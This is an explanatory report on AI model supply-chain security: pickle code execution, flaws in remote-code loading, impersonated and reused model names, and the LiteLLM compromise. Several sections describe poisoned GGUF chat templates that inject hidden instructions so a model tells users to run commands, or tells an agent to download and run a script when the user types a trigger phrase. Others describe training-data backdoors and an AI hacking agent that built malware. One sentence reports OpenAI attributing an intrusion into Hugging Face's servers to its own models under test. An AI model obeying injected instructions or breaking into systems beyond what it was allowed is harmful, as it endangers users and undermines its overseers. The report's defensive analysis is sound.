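# Securing the AI model supply chain: threats, adoption of controls and remaining gaps as reported in 2025

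## What a model supply chain is and what can be checked in it

A machine-learning model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. A training program sets the weights by processing data. Training a capable model is expensive, so many developers start from one that someone else has trained. They usually get it from a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish and download models. Hugging Face, launched in 2016, is the largest hub.

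The model supply chain consists of the people, data, software, files and services involved in taking a model from training to use. Definitions of its scope vary. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, starts the chain at dataset collection and ends it at deployment. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from a British innovation firm and a cyber-security centre at Oxford University, also includes chips, firmware and cloud infrastructure. The wider scope is reasonable because a compromised server can ruin a sound model. The narrower scope is more useful for scanning, signing and other controls specific to models, because they act mostly on files.

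### From data to deployment

A single published model can be the basis for many others. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found 146 models derived from Granite 3.1, a language model that IBM published on Hugging Face. Eighteen came directly from IBM's original. Five of those were fine-tunes, meaning that someone had trained the model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The other thirteen were quantised copies, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Two of the five fine-tunes had further models derived from them, and the whole lineage spanned five generations.

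Suppose a company wants to sort its customer mail and picks a quantised copy of a Granite model that someone else fine-tuned. The model reaches the company's servers in six steps.

| Step | Who acts | What changes hands | What the recipient takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Writers, web scrapers, annotators | Dataset files | The data match their description and nobody has planted examples in them |
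| Training | The producer, here IBM | Weights and configuration | The producer used the stated data and sound training software |
| Publication | The producer's staff, through a hub account | A model repository | The account belongs to the producer and the files are the ones it trained |
| Fine-tuning or compression | A third party, possibly one individual | A new repository with new weights | The third party started from the stated parent and made only the stated changes |
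| Download | A developer at the company | A local copy of the files | The name leads to the intended model, in the intended version |
| Deployment | Operations staff or a cloud provider | A server image holding the copy | The running files are the ones somebody approved |

Describing the model supply chain as a straight line simplifies it. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill et al., 2025) takes a list of eight events from earlier work and splits the data step alone into three: someone creates a text or picture, someone turns it into digital data, and someone compiles the results into a training set. These may be different people who never deal with one another. The chain can also loop, because one model's output can become another's training data, either by accident or through distillation, in which a small model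 learns to imitate a larger one.

Hugging Face requires little of someone publishing a model. The user chooses an owner, a name, a licence and whether the model is public, then uploads the files. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends a model card, a descriptive page with fields for the licence, the training datasets and the base model. The publisher fills these in, and Stalnaker and colleagues note that the work is mostly manual, which leaves room for error, ambiguity and omission even without intent to deceive.

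Some third parties publish an adapter instead of a complete new set of weights. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that modifies a base model when the two run together. The company then depends on two files from two parties. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a check must cover the base, the adapter and the link between them.

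A developer can download a model with one line of code containing its name. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the developer can also specify a version by giving a branch, a tag or a commit hash (a code that identifies one exact state of the repository). A publisher can later move a branch or tag to different files, but a commit hash always points to the same ones. A developer who gives no version gets whatever the main branch contains at the time.

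Deploying a model creates another copy of it and often involves another team. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) examines how Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many servers, fetches models. Some producers sign their models (the paper cites the chip maker NVIDIA), but operators still have to manually set up the signature check that runs when a server downloads one.

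### What a model repository contains

A model repository is one published entry on a hub. Hugging Face's *gpt2*, for example, holds the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The repository contains sixteen files and a folder, and eight contributors have made 26 recorded changes to it.

The weights take up nearly all the space. Two copies are 548 MB each. One is in safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and their labels, and the other is in pickle, an older Python format that can run code when a program opens it. There are also copies for other software frameworks. Three of these are in a format for phones and small devices, and quantisation roughly halves their size at each step, from 496 MB to 248 MB to 125 MB.

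The remaining files are small. A 665-byte configuration file gives settings such as the number of layers. Several tokenizer files define how software cuts text into the units the model processes. The model card is an 8 kB text file. Hugging Face puts a "Safe" label beside some files, including both 548 MB copies of the weights, but not beside the configuration file or the TensorFlow weights.

The GPT-2 entry contains no program code, so the model needs code from a separate library to run. *Hugging Face Model Repositories*, by the developer jifengwu2k (2026), explains that the configuration does not fully define the computation, and that the names attached to blocks of weights are conventions with meaning only in the code that reads them. Some repositories include their own Python files to supply the missing code. A user who wants to know exactly what will run therefore needs the weights,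 the configuration and the right version of the code.

### Why a model is harder to check than a software library

A developer who distrusts a software library can read its source code. Few do, but specialists can, and they publish what they find. A model's weights can't be read this way. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a library, which contains logic that people wrote, from a model, which contains behaviour shaped by data and optimisation. The GPT-2 weights, for example, are more than a hundred million numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them what the model will do with a given sentence.

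A model can also have many modified versions, which most libraries do not. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) collected 109,211 models linked by fine-tuning. Twenty-six of the original models had family trees more than a thousand models wide, and the longest chain was 40 steps deep. People use the modified versions too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to supervised fine-tunes, 16% to models with continued pre-training and 4% to quantised copies.

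Users of a software library can get a fix by updating. A fine-tuned model usually has its own full set of weights, so a correction to the parent model doesn't reach it until someone repeats the fine-tuning. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes lxyuan/distilbert-student, a model that classifies the sentiment of text. It had more than 655,000 downloads although a scanner had flagged its pickle file as able to run arbitrary code. Developers had fine-tuned it into 24 further models, of which only four had moved to safetensors and most had never been scanned. The original was also used in 449 code repositories and 82 applications hosted on Hugging Face, but the warning stayed on the original's page.

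Documentation gets thinner as models are derived from other models. Laufer and colleagues examined 1.86 million models and found a card for 67% of them. Where parent and child both had one, the parent's was about twice as long on average, and about 30% of derived models had cards with wording that indicates automatic generation. Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who reuse them, and only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users said that they trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. These figures are rough because the samples are small and only about one in fourteen of the invited publishers and one in nineteen of the invited users answered. They probably overstate how common the practice is, since people who care about the subject are more likely to answer a survey on it.

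### Four separate questions

Asking whether a model is "trusted" or "verified" involves at least four questions, each of which requires different evidence, although people often treat them as one.

Integrity means that a file is exactly the one its producer released. Users can check this by computing the file's cryptographic hash, a short code derived from its contents, and comparing it with the correct hash from a reliable source. The check covers only the files included in it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a producer signs the weights but not the templates and metadata, the small text files that shape what the model receives. Signing the whole bundle, and verifying it when the model runs, stops that attack. Quantisation causes a related problem, which *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines. The compressed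 copy is a different file, so a signature on the original does not verify it.

A file is authentic if its stated producer published it. This can be less obvious than the model's page suggests. OpenAI trained GPT-2, but the repository described above belongs to an account called openai-community, and a Hugging Face employee made its most recent listed change. Nothing is wrong with this arrangement, but a signature from the account holder would identify someone other than the organisation that trained the model.

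Provenance is the record of where a model came from and how it was made, including its training data, parent model and training code. The "base model" field on a model hub gives a small part of this record, and its accuracy depends on the person who filled it in.

Safety here means only that the model will do no harm when someone loads or uses it. A model can pass checks of integrity, authenticity and provenance and still be dangerous. For example, suppose a producer trains a spam filter on a well-known public dataset, unaware that an attacker has added messages that contain an odd phrase and are labelled "legitimate". The producer signs every file and publishes an accurate record that names the dataset. A company downloads the filter and confirms that the files are intact, the signature is the producer's and the record is true. The filter still lets through any message containing the odd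 phrase. Hidden behaviour of this sort is called a backdoor, and checking a signature does not detect it.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, a position paper from a 2025 machine-learning conference, makes the same distinction between the risk that an attacker replaces a model with something malicious and the risk that a producer trains the genuine model on poisoned data or with vulnerable software. It proposes signatures to address replacement and proofs about the datasets a producer used to help with poisoning. Dataset proofs help mainly after someone discovers that a particular dataset is bad; the company in the example could then at least find out that its filter is affected. Conversely, an unsigned model from an anonymous account with an empty card may be harmless, but its user has no good grounds for thinking so.

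### Scale, and what "state of practice" means

JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reports that Hugging Face gained 1.4 million new packages in 2025, 41% more than in the year before. Only Docker Hub, which distributes packaged server software, gained more. JFrog sells tools for storing and scanning software, so it has an interest in the subject, but a count of public entries is hard to distort. The figure measures only publication, and many of the packages may never be used.

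It is harder to establish what organisations actually do to secure models. The evidence comes from surveys, telemetry (data that a product records while customers use it) and researchers' measurements on public hubs. JFrog's report contains all three.

JFrog commissioned a survey of 1,508 security, development and operations professionals in eight countries. According to their answers, 53% of organisations host AI models themselves in some form. Surveys are the main way to learn about internal rules and intentions, which leave few public traces, but the results depend on who answers, how many people answer and how the questions are worded. For example, Plexal and GCSCC report that 78% of participants had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain, but their survey had 18 respondents, so the figure represents about 14 people.

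Telemetry does not depend on anyone's memory or candour. The number of Hugging Face files stored on JFrog's cloud platform rose from 12,750 to 43,823 in a year. Requests for such files grew about thirteenfold but still rounded to 0% of the platform's traffic. The data covers only JFrog's customers and omits models that developers download directly from Hugging Face to a laptop.

Outsiders can check measurements of model hubs, at least where researchers release their data. JFrog researchers reported 495 malicious models on Hugging Face. Nguyen and colleagues started from 16,977 models that a scanning company had flagged and found 3,757 of them named in public code, across 5,040 repositories. Both results should be read with some caution because a flag is only a scanner's verdict, and the flagged model with the most mentions was one of Hugging Face's own test files. Searching public code also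 misses models named in companies' private code.

The same control can therefore look different depending on the source. For scanning, a survey gives the share of firms that say they do it, telemetry gives the number of files that one product scanned, and a hub study gives the number of harmful files that a scanner misses. A firm can truthfully answer "yes" in the survey even if half its developers download models by a route that the scanner doesn't cover.

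## How loading a model can run hostile code

To use a model, a program must first load it by reading its files from disk and rebuilding the model in memory. Some file formats and loading libraries let whoever wrote the files run code on the user's computer during this step, so an attacker can do all the damage before anyone queries the model. The code has the same access as the program that loads the model, which on a company server can include passwords, cloud keys and internal databases.

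### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in serialisation format. It became a common way to store models because most machine-learning software uses Python and pickle can save almost any Python object. PyTorch, the leading framework for building models, saves them essentially as compressed pickle files.

A pickle file holds a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, describe how it works. The interpreter keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile from which it takes the most recent items first. Loading then goes roughly like this:

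1. Simple instructions put plain values on the stack, such as a number or a piece of text.
2. An import instruction gives the name of a Python function or class. The interpreter finds it in the software on the user's computer and puts it on the stack.
3. A call instruction runs that function, using values from the stack as its inputs, and puts the result on the stack.
4. At the stop instruction, the interpreter hands the top item to the program as the finished object.

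Pickle files can contain function calls because plain values are not enough to rebuild some objects. A library can specify a function for Python to call when it loads an object, such as one that reads weights from another file and returns them as an array. When a developer saves a model, Python writes the function's name and inputs into the pickle file.

The interpreter accepts the name of any function, so an attacker can write a file that names a function for running operating-system commands and supplies a command as its input. The interpreter then runs that command. The rest of the file can still rebuild a working model, so the user may notice nothing. Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011. According to Kellas and colleagues, malicious pickle files on Hugging Face have gathered details of the victim's system, stolen credentials and opened reverse shells, which give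 the attacker a command line on the victim's machine.

The interpreter also runs each instruction as it reaches it, without first checking that the whole file is valid. In February 2025, the software-security company ReversingLabs described two models that exploited this. Each file began with instructions that opened a reverse shell to a fixed internet address, followed shortly by an error that made the rest unreadable. ReversingLabs reproduced the effect with a harmless pickle file that writes a line of text to disk, inserting one invalid instruction just before the end. Python reported an error on loading, but only after it had written the text. Picklescan, the scanner that Hugging Face used, stopped at the same error and gave no warning about the function call before it.

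These two models look more like an experiment than an attack campaign. They did not imitate any popular model, and their author had compressed them in a format that PyTorch's normal loading function cannot open, so a user would have had to unpack them first. ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to handle broken files. ReversingLabs does not give a download count or name any victims.

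*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a pickle file from March 2026 that opened a reverse shell. The 10.2 KB file was the only content of a repository disguised as Qwen2, a well-known language model. The repository had 108 downloads in three days, but this figure does not show how many people opened the file. The only source for this case is one self-published account.

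### How much pickle is still in use

Between January 2023 and March 2025, Kellas and colleagues measured ten times which file formats were in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. The last measurement covered 16,661 repositories, of which about 44.9% contained a pickle file. Repositories with pickle files were downloaded more than 2.1 billion times a month. Those that also had a safetensors copy, such as GPT-2's, accounted for 1.7 billion of these downloads, and those with only pickle files accounted for over 400 million.

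The figure of 2.1 billion overstates how often anyone opens a pickle file, since a user of a repository with both formats may load only the safetensors copy. The 400 million figure is a better guide to exposure because those repositories had no safetensors copy. It counts downloads rather than people, however, and leaves out the many repositories with fewer than 1,000 downloads a month. Monthly downloads of pickle repositories were still rising when the data ended in March 2025, but any later move away from pickle is not included.

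PyTorch has a restricted loader for pickle files, called the weights-only unpickler, which rejects any file that calls a function outside a short permitted list. PyTorch introduced it in 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. To see how many models it could handle, Kellas and colleagues selected the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories and were able to analyse 1,426. In 219 of these, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function that was not on the list. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in the final month of the study. The percentage applies only to popular pickle-only repositories, not to all repositories that contain a pickle file.

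A refusal does not mean that a model is malicious. Many of the functions that the loader refused belong to ordinary libraries such as NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers. But a user who wants such a model has to extend the list of permitted functions or switch the protection off, and some libraries switch it off for everyone. Flair, a text-processing library, does this because its own models need functions that PyTorch does not permit. One of these models, which picks out names in English text, has had more than a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues could establish that it was harmless only by checking its instructions by hand and comparing them with Flair's source code, which few users would do for every model.

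Their own tool, PickleBall, replaces the single list with a separate one for each kind of model. It finds the functions needed to rebuild a model by analysing the source code of the library that will load it, starting with the model's class and working through the classes of its parts. During loading, it allows calls only to those functions. If a file imports anything else, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder that raises an error if used. A harmless model with an unexpected but unused import can therefore still load.

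In a test on 336 models, the PickleBall prototype stopped all 84 malicious ones but correctly loaded only 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. The researchers also had to edit some of the libraries' code by hand before the tool could analyse it. An attacker might still do harm by calling permitted functions in an unusual order or with unusual inputs, though the researchers knew of no attack that had done so.

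### Python code in the repository

When a loading library runs the Python files in a model repository, it runs code written by a stranger. Hugging Face's libraries therefore have a setting, trust_remote_code, that controls whether these files can run and is off by default.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and sound, shows how the trust_remote_code setting should work. It first reads the repository's configuration file, which names the pipeline, the code that coordinates the model's parts. If the pipeline is built into Diffusers, loading continues. If it is custom code from the repository, loading stops with a message that names the file and suggests inspecting it. The user can then load the model again with the setting switched on.

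The setting protects only people who read the code before agreeing to run it. It also has no effect on a script that a user starts by hand. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake OpenAI release with a malicious loading script of this kind.

Someone who reads a model's code before loading it may still run different code. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), a report for the security company Zafran, describes a flaw that allowed this in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models. Transformers records the exact version of the repository when it fetches the configuration, but in some cases it did not use that version when it fetched the code. A publisher with a good reputation could briefly add malicious code to attack anyone loading the model at that moment, then remove it. Transformers printed a warning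 that the file had changed, but ran it anyway. Hugging Face's security team acknowledged the flaw.

### Flaws in the loading library

Zaban and Shani's report mainly describes flaws in Diffusers that let a repository run its code with trust_remote_code switched off. All the flaws came from one design mistake. Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading the repository, then read the configuration again from disk and loaded whatever code it found, without a second check. Any code that the check missed but the loader found could therefore run despite the setting.

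Zaban and Shani found two ways to do this. In one, if the user specified no custom pipeline, the loader turned the empty setting into a file name and ran any file in the repository with that name. The check did not look for this file. The file could also supply a working pipeline, so the model behaved normally.

The other depended on timing. Diffusers fetched the configuration in one request and the remaining files in another, and by default each request took the newest version of the repository. An attacker could have a clean configuration pass the check, then swap it before the second request. The gap was only about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests, too short to target a particular person, but repeated brief swaps in a popular repository would affect some downloads. Specifying a commit hash would have prevented this.

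The GitHub user Vancir reported three more variants. In one, someone loaded a model from one repository with pipeline code from another, and Diffusers looked for the code only in the first. In the other two, the model was already on disk, so Diffusers skipped the download step and the check inside it.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws at the end of April 2026 with Diffusers 0.38.0, which moved the check to the point where the library loads code. GitLab's public advisory on Vancir's variants, *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), dates from 7 May. Zafran published its report on 27 July, by which time anyone who kept the library up to date had been protected for almost three months.

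The Hacker News reported 8.1 million downloads of the Diffusers library in July 2026. That figure includes repaired versions and does not measure how many people loaded a malicious model. Zaban and Shani name no victims. CISA, the American cyber-security agency, lists a proof of concept for the timing flaw but no actual attacks, in an entry carried by the vulnerability database GCVE (2026).

Zaban and Shani recount an attack on Hugging Face itself that used a similar weakness. In July 2026, a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software and ran code on one of its servers. The intruder then collected cloud credentials and reached several internal systems. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it was evaluating with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. As with unsafe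 model loading, the software treated files from a public repository as passive data when they could cause code to run.

### Chat templates in GGUF files

GGUF is a file format for running language models on ordinary computers. A single file holds the model's weights, usually quantised, along with its settings and a chat template. By July 2025, public platforms held more than 1.5 million GGUF files, according to Pillar Security (2025).

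A chat template is a small program written in Jinja, a language for assembling text. Before each reply, the software running the model uses the template to turn the conversation into the exact text the model reads. An attacker can write a template that adds an instruction to every conversation or, because templates can contain conditions, only to those in which the user types a certain phrase. The added text does not appear in the chat window.

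Pickle files can start a program directly, but most chat templates cannot. Software such as llama.cpp, which many people use to run GGUF models, processes the template in a restricted environment with no access to the operating system. The template can only change what the model reads, so the attack depends on a person or an AI agent acting on the model's output. On servers that process templates with unrestricted Jinja, a template may be able to run code itself.

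Pillar Security demonstrated malicious templates in 2025 and found that a Hugging Face page could display a clean template while the file for download contained a different one. It reported this to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, in June of that year. According to Pillar Security, the platforms did not consider this a vulnerability of their own and left users to vet models. Expecting users to do so is less reasonable when the page they consult shows them the wrong template.

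Attacks of this kind reached the public in November 2026. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports that the security project malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts.

An account called Mir2k had published two of them, both advertised as "uncensored". Each file had a Windows remote-control program attached to its end. GGUF software reads only the parts of a file listed in its header, so it ignored the extra data and the models worked normally. The templates were harmless until 26 November, when the attacker replaced them with versions that told the model to begin every answer with a command. A user who copied the command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, would extract the hidden program and start it.

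The other account, timdedid, had published three models with no hidden program. When a trigger phrase appeared, their template inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) identifies the phrase as "What is". The attack could work only if the user had given an agent permission to execute commands, but then nobody had to copy anything.

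The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Mir2k's two accounted for 1,946 of these and timdedid's three for 482. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article by 黃 for the Hong Kong news site HK01, gives a total of 2,807 by the time Hugging Face had removed all five, on 29 November. Düzgün explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, although Düzgün's headline calls the downloaders victims. The number of infected computers is probably much lower. Copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the template that led users to run it. ThreatRoundup also notes that loading any of the five models did no harm by itself.

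### Repositories built by an AI agent

In the same week, JFrog found a set of repositories in which one attacker had combined several of these routes. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a summary of JFrog's research, a new account published a fake version of a Llama language model on 24 November. Its configuration file pointed to malicious Python files, which ran if the user had enabled trust_remote_code. Two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template contained code designed to escape Jinja's restrictions. PyTorch's restricted loader would have blocked the pickle files and Transformers would have blocked the template, but neither would have blocked the Python files once a user had enabled trust_remote_code.

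The code collected passwords and access tokens from the server it ran on and uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. In a company's network monitoring, the upload could look like ordinary traffic to a site its developers use every day.

Fourteen seconds after the first upload, the code ran on the machine that had created it. It sent back data that included an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks. JFrog concluded from this data, with high confidence, that the author was ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

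Five hours later the same account published another model, which had Python files but no weights. Hugging Face displayed no warning about it. The company disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, including nine malformed test uploads. JFrog found no data stolen from a real victim, and ThreatRoundup gives no download count.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a safer replacement for pickle. Because a safetensors file contains no instructions to import or call functions, the loader has nothing to execute. The loader also rejects any file that the declared weights do not fill exactly, which prevents attackers from attaching a program to the end. Kellas and colleagues regard the format as secure and cite independent audits in support.

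Safetensors protects only the weights file, not the rest of the repository. The clearest example is the November 2026 model that had no weights. A rule requiring safetensors would not have blocked it, because it contained no pickle file.

| Where the hostile content is | Do safetensors weights prevent it? | What else can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls in a pickle file | Yes, if nobody opens an old pickle copy in the same repository | PyTorch's restricted loader |
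| A program attached after the weights | Yes | Rebuilding a GGUF file without the extra data |
| Python files in the repository | No | Leaving trust_remote_code off, or reading the code and specifying a commit hash |
| The chat template | No, because the template is in a separate file | A restricted template engine, which blocks code but not misleading text; a template that someone has reviewed |
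| A file built to exploit a bug in the loader | No | Updating the library |
| Behaviour learned in training | No | None of the loading controls |

Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the original pickle file for users with older software, and someone can still load that file by accident.

Any program that reads complicated files can also contain mistakes, so even a format without executable content needs a well-written loader. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Illegal or restricted content*, someone who uploaded a 44-byte test file claims that it exploits a missing size check in a Python program for reading GGUF files. The uploader labels the result a denial of service, meaning that it disables the program without giving an attacker control.

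Neither safetensors nor PickleBall protects against backdoors. A loader can control which functions run, but a backdoor needs only the ordinary calculations that every model performs.

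## Impersonated publishers, reused names and compromised software

Safe file formats and restricted loaders give limited protection to someone who trusts the wrong source. An attacker can publish a repository that resembles a well-known one, or register an account name that its owner has given up, so that old references to that account lead to the attacker's files. An attacker can also steal a genuine software project's credentials and release a malicious version of it, or break into the hub.

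Users have three main checks against these attacks, but none is enough for all four. They can pin a version by requesting one exact version instead of the latest. They can verify the publisher by confirming independently who controls the account. They can also require a cryptographic signature from the real producer.

| Attack | Pinned version | Verified publisher | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike repository | No, because the user pins a version of the fake | Yes | Yes, if the user requires the real producer's signature on everything that runs |
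| Reused account name | Yes | No, if the user checks only the name | Yes, if the user checks for the original producer's key |
| Compromised library | Yes, if the user pinned a version from before the attack | No, because the project is genuine | Only if the signature proves that the release came from the project's normal build process |
| Breach of the hub | Only if the user's own software checks the files against the pinned hash | No | Yes, if the producer keeps the signing key outside the hub |

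### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information from text. According to The Hacker News (2026), the genuine repository was openai/privacy-filter. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a copy called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list.

The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to a genuine OpenAI document. The main difference was an instruction to download the whole repository and start a script by hand. The script first ran a dummy model that printed fake training results as a decoy. It then called a function, named to look like an integrity check, that fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden PowerShell window. Because the command was on another site, the attacker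 could change it without editing the repository. A scan of only the repository's files would not have found the final malware.

The command downloaded a second script, which requested administrator rights and configured Microsoft Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program, to ignore the next download. That download collected browser passwords, login cookies, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the hidden command failed without an error message. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password and key stored on it.

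The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads. Some real users probably downloaded the files too, since the trending list makes a repository more visible, but the number of infected computers is unknown.

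Some of the suspect accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April, almost two weeks earlier, under names that suggested versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and other popular models. All six contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

### Popularity as evidence of safety

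A model's popularity is weak evidence that it is safe, even though a large number of users might be expected to notice a problem. Attackers can produce the popularity figures themselves, as the fake Privacy Filter shows. Even genuine popularity proves little, since many people downloaded the sentiment model lxyuan/distilbert-student although a scanner had flagged it.

Attackers have since faked popularity on a larger scale. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign that JFrog uncovered in late November 2026. The attackers created at least 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which are pages that host demos and applications, and linked them to at least 1,559 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. The pages offered cheats for the game Roblox and led to password-stealing malware. The attackers' accounts gave one another about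 340,000 GitHub stars (the equivalent of likes), roughly 200 per repository. Most of the 175 Hugging Face accounts involved had been created the previous year, so an account's age is also weak evidence that it is trustworthy.

This campaign was aimed at game players, but lookalike models remain common. Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (October 2026) reported mass impersonation of Qwen2 on Hugging Face. People who thought they were starting Qwen2 started cryptocurrency-mining software instead, and one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

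Verifying the publisher would have stopped the Privacy Filter attack. The safest way is to follow the link to the hub from the producer's own website. A link from the hub to the producer doesn't prove that the publisher is genuine, since the fake card also linked to OpenAI's document.

A signature helps only if it covers everything the user runs. ITPro's *Hackers are using GitHub to push fake ChatGPT and Claude apps* describes a campaign that the security company Check Point named Yoba. Each malicious download ran malware alongside a genuine ChatGPT or Claude installer with a valid signature, so a user who checked only the installer would have found nothing wrong.

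### Account names that change hands

Hugging Face identifies each model by an account name and a model name. When an owner deletes an account, Hugging Face makes the account name available again. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how an attacker could exploit this, using a method it called model namespace reuse.

Unit 42 explains the risk of reused names with an invented organisation, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. Other developers write the name DentalAI/toothfAIry into their programs, which download the model when they need it. If DentalAI deletes its account, the downloads fail. An attacker can then register the name DentalAI and upload a malicious model called toothfAIry. The downloads start working again, but they deliver the attacker's files.

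The failed downloads give developers a reason to investigate, but they get no such warning if another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI and transfers the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. The redirect continues after the buyer deletes the old account but stops as soon as someone else registers that name. Requests for DentalAI/toothfAIry then go to that person's files, with no interruption to alert users.

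Companies that get their models from a cloud provider can be affected too, because some cloud catalogues fetch models from Hugging Face by name. In Model Garden, the catalogue in Google's Vertex AI service for building and running models, a green check mark beside a Hugging Face model meant that Google had verified that the model could run on the service. The mark did not show who currently controlled the account. Unit 42 found several models that still had the mark although their owners had deleted their accounts.

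Unit 42 registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the container running it, which was isolated and had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. They repeated the attack on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and obtained the permissions of the server process running the model. They removed the malicious code after each test. Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns, also listed several models with names that an attacker could claim.

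Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose owners have deleted their accounts. Vertex AI no longer deploys models marked as orphaned. This reduces the risk but may not eliminate it, because an attacker who registers a deleted account's name between two scans makes the account exist again. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describes no equivalent change at either company. It warned that any organisation that fetches models by name alone was still at risk.

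The researchers also searched GitHub and found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to models under names anyone could register. The references appeared in default settings, documentation and example notebooks as well as in the main code. These findings show that projects were exposed, but not that any were harmed. Unit 42 carried out the takeovers itself as demonstrations, and it names no criminal who has used the method.

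Pinning a commit hash stops this attack. The new owner's repository would contain the requested commit only if the owner had copied the original history, in which case the user would get the original files. Loading the model from an internal copy also works. Checking the account name doesn't help, because it is the name the developer intended.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Developers usually install it from PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions there, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Datadog Security Labs points out that they compromised the real project rather than publishing a package with a similar name.

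The attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner for software security flaws. Outsiders could trigger an automated workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository. According to a report quoted in Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*, a bot exploited this workflow on 28 February and stole an access token. Aqua Security, Trivy's developer, repaired the visible damage but left some of the access in place. Three weeks later, a criminal group called TeamPCP used that access to resume the attack.

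LiteLLM's build process, which tests and packages each release, automatically ran the security scanner Trivy. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the compromised scanner gave TeamPCP the password or token that LiteLLM's maintainer used to publish on PyPI, which let the group upload its own versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) calls Trivy only the suspected origin, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the stolen credentials to Trivy.

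The malware searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address the LiteLLM project did not own. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the part of LiteLLM that runs as a server. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes every time it starts, so the code could run even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

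A bug in the malware exposed it. The added file made each new process start others, which exhausted the resources of a machine at the research company FutureSearch and crashed it. Integrity360, a security firm, puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC, just over an hour after the first malicious upload. Trend Micro argues that without the bug, the theft might have continued unnoticed.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, Snyk about three hours and PyPI 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI blocked the package. PyPI also received its first report 79 minutes after the upload, which is hard to reconcile with LiteLLM's figure.

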